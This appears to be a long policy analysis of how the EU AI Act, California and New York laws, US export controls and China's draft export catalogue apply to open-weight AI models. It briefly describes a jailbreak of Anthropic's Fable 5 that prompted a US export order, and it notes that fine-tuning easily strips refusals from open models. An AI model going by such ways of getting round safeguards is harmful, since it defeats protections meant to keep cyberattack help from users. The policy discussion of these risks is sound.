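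Signing the Code may add little work for a company that already has a written safety policy, but it would add a lot for several open-weight developers. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the policies of eight developers with the Code and found no public safety framework for three of them. Judging by the order of companies in the institute's companion table, *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), these were DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Meta had published a framework despite refusing to sign the Code, but according to Özcan and colleagues it released an advanced series of open models without publicly assessing them against that framework.

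The Commission could make the Code less voluntary by approving it through a formal decision, which under the Act would give it general validity throughout the EU. That would settle which measures apply to Meta or Moonshot, but it would not make the measures easier to enforce against either company.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek's R1, an open model from early 2025, is therefore still within this grace period, while K3 and GLM-5.3 must already comply.

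The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. A laboratory that earns €50 million a year could therefore be fined 30 percent of its turnover, compared with at most 3 percent for a large technology company. On paper, the Act is quite severe towards laboratories that depend on investment and release their best models for free.

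For open-weight models, a recall is a weaker tool than a fine. A recall order could make Moonshot delete K3 from its own pages and stop selling access to it in Europe, but it would not remove copies that others already have.

Requests for information are likely to matter more in the early stages, because they are easy to make and the Commission lacks many of the facts it needs. For K3, it could ask how many tokens Moonshot used in training, which would settle the compute question. Under the Commission's guidance, companies that have not signed the Code should expect more of these requests, so Meta and the Chinese developers are likely recipients.

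Since the summer of 2026, the European Commission has run a complaints channel for companies that build products on someone else's model and believe that its developer has broken the rules. A software company in Lyon that uses K3, for example, could complain that Moonshot never supplied the information the company needs for its own compliance. The company may hesitate, because it chose K3 for its price and could lose it. But users of an open model depend less on the developer's goodwill than customers of a closed service do, since their copies keep working whatever happens.

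### California's vetoed bill

American states have moved away from controlling what happens to a model after release. California's legislature came closest to doing so in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down fully. It also had to take reasonable care that the model, including modified copies, would not cause or help cause a disaster, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on vital infrastructure doing at least $500 million in damage.

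The shutdown rule alarmed open-weight developers because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Lawmakers amended the bill so that the rule covered only copies under the developer's control. The amended rule required little of developers whose weights were already public.

The rule on modified copies was harder to fix. The original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy of a covered model unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million, in which case the modifier became responsible. Almost everyone who alters an open model spends far less. If someone had removed a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars, the original developer would therefore still have had to answer for whether it had taken reasonable care to prevent the harm that followed.

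Meta, venture capital firms and academics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that this would discourage companies from publishing weights, because no developer can predict what thousands of strangers will do with a model. Supporters, led by the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that its thresholds spared small developers. Both sides had a point. Fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily that a developer can foresee it and test for it before release, but cannot prevent it. For a dangerous enough model, "reasonable care" might therefore have meant keeping the weights private. Whether that would have been a flaw in the bill or its purpose depends on how dangerous one expects such models to be.

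Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could create a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. GLM-5.3, a fairly small model with strong hacking skills, gives that objection some support.

The EU has a less explicit version of the rule on modified copies. The European Commission makes anyone who heavily modifies a systemic-risk model responsible for the modified version, partly because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen such a large change. This implies that the original developer's risk assessment should cover lighter changes, including the removal of refusals. However, this falls under a duty to assess and mitigate risk, and the EU does not specify who is responsible for a particular disaster.

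### What the state laws ask now

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. It has no shutdown rule and does not hold developers responsible for modified copies. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when releasing it, on matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The law counts a model as released when the developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, so posting the weights online triggers the duty, as does opening a paid service.

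Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they judge and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights, so the duty to protect weights ends when they are published, as it does under the EU's Code. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger.

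Companies can meet much of what the state laws require with the work they do to comply with EU rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, is a sample policy for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's Code and also on SB 53. The overlap between the Code and SB 53 makes it easier for a company already following one to follow the other, but does little for a company following neither.

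New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model. The legislature's original version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given New York close to a veto over dangerous open-weight releases, because a ban can work only at the point of release. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill on condition that lawmakers rewrite it along the lines of California's law. Under the final version, large developers must publish their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

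Disclosure laws appeal to developers of open weights, who can comply fully and still publish even if their reports describe serious risks. The laws give the public information at the moment of release, which helps defenders prepare, but neither SB 53 nor the rewritten RAISE Act allows an official to stop the release.

### Developers outside the jurisdiction

All these laws work best on companies with offices, customers or money in the place that passed them. Epoch AI estimates that all the Chinese models released by 20 October 2026 fell below California's threshold, which would put them outside its law. A Chinese laboratory that exceeded the threshold would have to produce a release report, but the heavier duties would apply only if its group earned more than $500 million a year. To enforce any of these duties, the state would have to pursue a company that might own nothing there.

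The EU's position is stronger in law, because a foreign developer comes under the AI Act just by uploading a model to a public download site. If the model has systemic risk, the developer's representative in the EU must keep the model's documentation for ten years and answer the Commission's questions. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the regulators why.

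The duty to appoint a representative gives the Commission someone to contact only if the developer cooperates, since a company willing to ignore the safety duties can ignore this one too. The open-source exemption removes the duty for models below the systemic-risk threshold, so the EU has given up its main point of contact for most foreign open models.

The Commission can still restrict a developer's access to the European market. Moonshot wants licence fees from large companies that sell access to K3, some of which have European customers, and a fine or an order to withdraw the model could reduce that income. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence and collects no fees from others who run it, so the Commission has less to threaten beyond Z.ai's own paid services. A university group or anonymous team that posts weights and sells nothing has even less to lose.

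If a developer's terms clearly exclude the EU, the provider's duties pass to any company that builds the model into a product for Europe. That company would have to document training it did not carry out and, for a systemic-risk model, assess and reduce the risks. The regulator can fine such a company, and most companies in that position would probably choose another model. The rule does not work against a developer that says nothing about Europe and ignores the Commission's letters, because that developer remains the provider.

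## American export controls and the exception for published weights

California and New York let developers decide whether to publish weights. Federal export law can override that choice by requiring a company to get the government's permission before sending a technology abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this power on two closed models, and their developer took them offline worldwide. The department has never used it on open weights, partly because the regulations do not cover technology that is already public.

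### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover most goods, software and technology in American commerce, with the tightest rules for items that have military as well as civilian uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Sending an advanced chip to Malaysia is an export, and so is emailing its design there. Showing the design to a Malaysian engineer in Texas also counts, because the regulations treat releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. This rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees.

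Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. BIS lists controlled items by code. In 2025 it created code 4E091 for AI model weights, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. BIS consults other departments on licence applications and can grant them, refuse them or attach conditions. Items not specifically listed can go to most countries without a licence. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for a particular item or customer, which takes effect without public consultation.

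The regulations do not cover "published" technology and software, including model weights that anyone can download and pass on. Books and library collections also count as published, as do files on a website open to everyone. A company that sends a closed model's weights to one customer in Singapore is exporting technology, but if it posts the same file publicly on Hugging Face, the regulations no longer apply to the file. The exception lets scientists publish without asking permission, and there is little point in controlling information that an adversary can read in a library.

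The exception leaves cautious developers subject to regulations that others avoid by publishing their weights. A developer that gives its weights to thirty vetted safety researchers and forbids them to share the files has not published the weights, so the regulations still apply.

BIS can narrow the exception, as it has for encryption. Published encryption software stays subject to the regulations unless its source code is also public, and developers of non-standard encryption must also notify the government. Narrowing the exception in a similar way for AI weights would require a change to the regulations.

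### Two decisions to leave open weights alone

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of powerful models with public weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the models, compare it with warning signs set in advance, and act if the danger grew, possibly by limiting the publication of weights.

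NTIA's advice suited a technology whose dangers were still mostly speculative. But releases are permanent, and much of the evidence about a model arrives after its weights are public, so monitoring often comes too late to restrict that model. Monitoring can still inform a decision about the next American model. It is also the only part of NTIA's advice that works on Chinese models, since Washington cannot refuse their developers permission to publish.

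Six months later BIS drew up the first American licence requirement for weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described it as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), sorted recipients mainly by where their parent company had its headquarters. A Japanese company could have received controlled weights without a licence if it stored them in a facility that met certain security standards. That facility could have been outside Japan, but not in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. A Brazilian company would have needed a licence to receive the same weights on its own servers.

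The rule also covered some weights that foreigners produced. If a developer in Brazil trained a closed model above the threshold in a data centre equipped with American-controlled chips, the weights would have come under American law wherever they were sent. The law would still have applied if someone fine-tuned the model abroad or compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. BIS warned cloud providers to ask certain foreign customers whether they planned to export the models they were training.

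None of this applied to a developer that published its weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, and no open model was then known to have reached the threshold. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives the practical reason that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. An essay in Just Security objected more broadly to controls on open models, arguing that people would get around them and that the United States would lose influence. The exclusion gave developers an incentive to publish, but probably a weak one, since few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid a licence application.

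The rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The formal repeal came eighteen months later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips in foreign data centres. The repeal took effect on 19 November and removed both category 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Since then the list of controlled items has had no entry for model weights, open or closed.

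### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The Commerce Department acted against a single company even without an enforced rule. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to apply for a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

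The trigger was apparently a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Reddie writes that an Amazon researcher found it and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Lutnick did not describe the problem in his letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

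The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct for the export controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who said that Anthropic's reaction to the concerns had damaged the government's trust. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The two sides were already in conflict because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government did not publish its technical evidence with the order, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the danger justified it.

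Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The 2018 Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts that these powers authorise an order this broad, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The military-intelligence provision is limited to particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person worldwide.

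The firm's larger objection is that remote use of a closed model is not an "export", because customers receive only answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had it. Lutnick could respond that a model able to write working attack code gives a foreign user much the same help as a controlled technical document. But that argument depends on the answers being dangerous, and the order covered all use of the models.

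Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Many customers had also built the models into other products, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that an American firm's software might pass on a foreign contractor's request without anyone noticing.

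On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but he did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, but courts rarely rule on an order that the government has withdrawn, so the government could try the same legal theory again. It may not need to, since OpenAI agreed, shortly after Anthropic took its models offline, to let officials approve every customer for its GPT-5.6 model, according to Dawn.

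### Why the same order fails on published weights

The order worked because every request to Fable 5 passed through servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. If Lutnick had sent the same letter to Amazon about Ergo, the strongest American open model, Amazon could have closed its own service and deleted its copy of the files. But a programmer in Toronto who had already downloaded Ergo could have kept running it without Amazon. Some customers turned to open models after the June shutdown for this reason.

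Amazon would also have had a simple legal defence, because the regulations do not cover published weights and an is-informed letter can require a licence only for items they cover. The government could change the definition of "published", but it would then be asking companies to stop exporting something that foreigners could already copy from one another.

An order to Z.ai would have even less effect. American export law can reach a foreign product if the producer used American technology to make it. The Diffusion Rule would have applied this principle to closed weights, but the November 2026 repeal removed that provision. Even under the provision, BIS would have had to punish a Chinese company for posting a file from China, and the file would still be online. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still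 reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Whether an order could stop a release

One such point is just before an American developer uploads its weights, when they are still private and the exception does not yet apply. In some ways Lutnick's legal theory fits this case better than Anthropic's, the one he used it for. Uploading weights to a public site sends the model itself abroad, whereas Anthropic's customers received only answers. The risk of diversion is also clearer, because a developer that publishes weights cannot keep them from Chinese or Russian intelligence services.

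The developer could reasonably reply that uploading the weights takes them out of the regulations and never needs a licence, because the regulations list posting on a public website as one way to publish technology. Researchers and software companies have long relied on this reading. The government would answer that the licence requirement applied to the weights while they were private, and that a company cannot escape an order by doing what it forbids. Neither side could be sure of winning. BIS could settle the question, at least under its own rules, by excluding some weights from the definition of "published", as it did with encryption.

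In practice, officials also need to know about a release before it happens. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes a voluntary 30-day review of new models' cyber risks under an executive order of 2 June 2026, but the resulting framework leaves out open models. An American developer could therefore publish a powerful model before anyone in the government had examined it. A rule requiring advance notice of large releases would solve this problem without officials having to decide in advance which models to block.

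Export law restricts transfers to foreign persons, so a developer could still give its weights to Americans, who would then have to keep them from everyone else. In the 1990s, American companies sold strong encryption at home and weaker versions abroad, but the strong versions spread anyway. Supporters of PGP, an encryption program, legally exported its source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned. Printing would be impractical for Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page, but a single American recipient could copy the files abroad over the internet.

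### Are weights speech?

Any order to stop publication would face a challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Licences for encryption software raised the same issue in the 1990s, and opponents of controls on weights often cite the cases that followed.

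Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The government told him that he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled in his favour by two to one. They reasoned that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to one another, though they stressed that much software is not expressive. They also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little chance of a prompt court review. The full court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. The best-known ruling that code is speech is therefore not a binding precedent.

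Other courts were more favorable to the government. In 1996 a judge rejected a challenge by Philip Karn, an engineer whom the State Department had allowed to export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech and still upheld the restriction. In 2000 another appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it, and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

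Supporters of open weights can build on these cases. Weights contain information, and in a 2011 case about pharmacies' prescription records, the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, then publish altered versions to test their ideas. Releasing a model is partly a way for a laboratory to show other scientists what it has found.

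Opponents of treating weights as speech argue that they are closer to a machine than to an essay, because a training process sets the numbers rather than an author, and people don't read them to learn Moonshot's views. The judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that people read and write source code. Weights look more like object code, the version of a program that computers execute, which the ruling did not cover. Supporters can answer that people also need a machine to play a recorded song, and that researchers extract ideas from weights, though slowly and with special tools.

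A 2001 case suggests how a court might treat limits on publishing weights. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court held that computer code can be speech even in a form that only machines can use, but it upheld a ban on posting the program because the ban targeted what the program did. If judges took the same approach to weights, the government could restrict a model because it can break into computers, but not because it expresses political views that officials dislike. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

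### What a licensing system would need

For restrictions aimed at a product's function, courts usually ask whether the government has an important interest and whether the rule burdens more speech than it needs to. Officials must also show that the rule would materially reduce the harm. Preventing cyberattacks would easily count as an important interest, but the rule's effect would be harder to prove. The Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro already outscores Amazon's Ergo on the index that Raschka uses, so if the government barred Amazon from publishing Ergo, a judge could fairly ask what an attacker would lose. The government would have a much better case for barring a company from publishing the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, because no open model matches it.

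Whether a licensing rule is constitutional depends on its procedure as well as the reason for it. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a licensing body to decide quickly and, if it wanted to forbid a film, to go to court itself and prove its case. The Court later allowed simpler procedures for permits that do not depend on what the speaker says, but officials still need clear standards and applicants need access to a court. A weights licence based only on measured capability might qualify for the simpler procedures.

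The June order would do badly on either standard. Lutnick gave no specific reason for his concern, named no test that Anthropic could pass and set no end date. The ordinary licensing process is better, but it has gaps. BIS must decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the applicant may wait indefinitely after a referral. The 2018 Act also exempts BIS decisions from the usual form of court review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

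A stronger system would publish the capabilities that trigger a review, such as breaking into a browser without human help, and give government testers a fixed period to check for them. As a first step, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS set technical thresholds in an existing holding category for newly controlled items, so that developers know what concerns the government. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

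If officials miss the deadline, free-speech law favours letting the developer publish, but that could put a dangerous model's weights permanently in public hands. CAISI's assessments of the GLM models took about three weeks, so a limit of 30 to 60 days might give testers enough time, at least for a small number of models. If they found a serious danger, the government could ask a judge to extend the block and show the judge the evidence in private.

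Even a well-designed system could become pointless before a case was decided. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. It could similarly drop a case against an American laboratory seeking permission to release its weights if a Chinese competitor published an equally capable model first.

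## China's proposed licences for sending model weights abroad

Chinese officials, unlike American ones, could refuse Moonshot or Z.ai permission to publish a model. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology moved towards using that power in Announcement 48. It contains a draft proposal to add 23 AI technologies, including the weights of very large models, to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. In the same notice, the ministries ordered companies to register exports of these technologies with MOFCOM, starting that day.

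### The draft catalogue

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Most of the recent additions concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, industries that China dominates, according to ChinaTalk. In 2020 the government also added algorithms, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business, according to The Straits Times. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, notes that the catalogue rests on general trade law and is separate from China's controls on goods with military uses.

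The draft would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six AI technologies that the ministries would prohibit and 17 that they would restrict. The prohibited group includes models trained on "core data", the legal category for China's most sensitive information, and AI that can write and disguise malicious code for attacks on vital infrastructure, defence or government systems. The restricted group includes some tools for finding software flaws, certain chip designs, and translation technology for Chinese and minority languages.

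The entry that matters most for open-weight models restricts the "core technology" of any model that meets one of the tests for compute, size or global rank. Core technology includes the finished weights, checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, the model's architecture, and methods that make training or running it more efficient. A laboratory could therefore need a licence to send such a model's training code to a foreign partner, even if the weights stayed in China.

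Public comments closed on 15 November, and the catalogue does not appear to have become final since. Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg report, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, still described it as a draft on 17 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also describes it as a draft. That article is dated 3 December, although the law firm may have written it earlier.

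### The duty to register

Until the final catalogue takes effect, a company must register on MOFCOM's online platform before it exports any of the 40 technologies. The duty also covers exports that began before 16 October but were not complete by then. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology to a foreign party or licenses it for use abroad, and when a foreign party gains ownership or control of the technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give a licence to use model weights as an example. MOFCOM can add other cases.

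Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, which is easy for the size test but much harder for the global rank test.

Having to register an export does not mean a company needs a licence for it. MOFCOM says it wants to learn what companies plan to export and to guard against risks. But registration gives Chinese officials advance notice of some exports, including open releases, while the American government gets no such notice.

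ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which MOFCOM had imposed a temporary registration duty, and expects the ministry to use the registration information to decide what to license. It also links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese startup that moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the proposed catalogue, they could object to a similar sale on export-control grounds, so a laboratory might not escape Chinese rules by moving its headquarters abroad.

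### Four routes abroad

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and kept the weights private. The model meets the size test, so the draft would restrict its core technology. The laboratory's obligations would then depend on how it serves foreign customers, because MOFCOM mainly asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| Route | What goes abroad | Requirement under the draft | Registration now |
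|---|---|---|---|
| Online service run from China | The model's answers | No export licence | Apparently none |
| Weights licensed to a foreign customer | A copy that the customer runs | Ordinary licence | Required |
| The laboratory's own servers abroad | A copy that the laboratory still controls | Licence, which MOFCOM may grant automatically | Unclear if no other party is involved |
| Open release | A copy that anyone can download | Automatic licence promised for restricted technology | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered |

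Selling access online is the simplest way to serve foreign users without a licence. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said the controls would not apply when foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June, when it treated foreign use of Anthropic's models as an export.

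The Chinese exclusion covers only the service, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a company could still need a licence if it also gave customers model files or controlled technical documents. If the laboratory wanted to serve European customers from a data centre in Singapore, it would first have to send the weights there, and MOFCOM would treat that transfer as an export.

If the laboratory licensed the weights to a hospital in Jakarta, it would need an ordinary export licence, even if it kept all its intellectual property. Under China's existing procedure, an exporter applies before it begins serious negotiations. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether to allow the export in principle, then another 15 to check the signed contract. The process could delay a sale by a couple of months, and officials could refuse.

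MOFCOM considers it less risky for a laboratory to send weights to its own servers abroad, because the laboratory keeps control of them. It has therefore proposed automatic licences for these transfers. A model hosted on another company's cloud may not qualify. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai already sells its models through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services. Models with public weights would be exempt, but a private model above the thresholds would probably need an ordinary licence before Amazon could host it.

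The exclusion also covers "lightweight" models that run on a customer's own device. This is odd, because the weights leave China and a skilled user could extract them from a phone or laptop. Lightweight models are probably excluded because a compressed model reveals less of the laboratory's technology than the original. MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight", and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on the label alone.

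The draft would make it easier to give weights to everyone than to one customer. A laboratory would need an ordinary licence to send weights to a hospital in Jakarta, but MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, promises an automatic licence for publishing the same weights worldwide. The American exception for published weights has a similar effect. The difference is deliberate in China, where the ministry says it wants to support open-source development.

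### What a new open release would need

Akin reads the exemption for public technology, which applies to Kimi K3, as covering every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. But the exemption covers only technology that has become public, so K3's training code could still need a licence if Moonshot kept it private.

A new model has no such protection before its first release. MOFCOM does not appear to accept the argument, which American developers can make, that posting weights online takes them out of the export rules. If it did, it would have no reason to offer automatic licences for open-source exports. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Caixin (财新网), makes the same distinction between past and future releases.

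MOFCOM's spokesperson said companies with automatic licences would basically be able to export as soon as they filed. Chinese officials already use automatic licences for some goods, mainly to keep track of trade, and must approve anyone who applies correctly. If they treated models the same way, a developer could upload its weights after filing a form. But the ministry has not explained the procedure for models, and Akin says only that easier treatment "may be available".

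It is unclear whether officials could delay or refuse an automatic licence because of safety concerns. If not, the licence would do little more than notify the government of a release. The power to delay or refuse licences would give China a way to stop a dangerous release, but developers would be less certain about when they could publish.

The ordinary procedure is also designed for exports that have a customer and a contract, which an open release lacks. MOFCOM's registration form has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases or to code that companies share within a group. The ministry has not said which model licences count as open source. Kimi K3's terms require some large companies to sign an agreement before selling access to the model. If Moonshot released another large model on those terms, it might need an automatic licence for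 the public files and an ordinary one for each agreement with a foreign cloud provider.

Models with strong hacking skills could be harder to export, because automatic licences would apply only to restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The draft restricts some AI tools that find software flaws and prohibits some that generate malicious code. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can do some of both. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say that classification may depend on whether a system mainly serves a sensitive purpose, as well as on what it can do. On that reading, a general model would probably avoid the ban. If officials looked only at capability, a developer might be barred from sending a strong enough model's weights abroad by any route.

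MOFCOM could treat a fine-tuned open model as a version of public technology or as a new export. If a Chinese company retrained Kimi K3 on medical records and wanted to publish the result, the new version would still have 2.8 trillion parameters, but its altered weights would not yet be public. An automatic licence would place a small burden on each company, but many small teams modify open models and most have no export lawyer.

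### The first registrations

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. According to IT之家's report on the post, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, both companies then went ahead with open releases and licensed their technology for use abroad.

The registrations took at most six days, since the duty began on 16 October. This suggests that the process can be quick, at least for well-known companies in a week when the government wanted to reassure the industry. But the claim comes from an account close to the state, and the reports do not specify which models the companies registered. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the registrations an "approval", which is misleading because the companies had only registered, as required, and MOFCOM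 had not yet started licensing.

DeepSeek's case also suggests that companies may be interpreting the duty broadly. According to ChinaTalk, no DeepSeek model had met the size or compute test by 20 October. DeepSeek may have registered because its model ranked highly, because it was exporting another listed technology, or as a precaution.

Other leading developers kept publishing model weights. Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, almost three weeks after the duty began. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, but companies also withhold weights for commercial reasons.

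### Rules on models inside China

Before the October draft, China's main rules on generative AI covered services offered to the public in China. Measures in force since August 2023 require providers whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews these services and publishes lists of those it has registered.

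The assessment deals largely with content. Under technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, providers must check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. Unacceptable answers include those that undermine state power or promote discrimination. Under the same requirements, a company that builds its service on another developer's model must choose one that the authorities have registered. A Chinese company that wants to launch a public chatbot therefore has good reason to avoid an unregistered foreign model, even if the weights are free.

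The 2023 measures do not apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so a university laboratory could publish weights without registering a service. Companies such as Moonshot run chatbots in China and have to meet the content rules. If a developer trains its model to meet those rules, the weights that foreign users download still reflect some of that training. Other people can remove its effects by retraining the model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China.

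Standards for releasing and reusing open models are less developed. The cybersecurity standards committee warned in its 2024 framework on AI safety that flaws in a foundation model can spread to systems built from it. This is a particular problem for open models, because a developer may not know whose systems have inherited a flaw. In early November 2026 an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, said that the government was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers, according to Ding and Anderson. Most Chinese technical standards are voluntary, so new ones would probably bind developers only if regulators required compliance for something else, such as registration or an export licence.

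### From private meetings to a tiered system

Before it published the draft, MOFCOM led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, Reuters reported in early July. A later Reuters story, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), reports that the talks also covered models the companies had not yet released.

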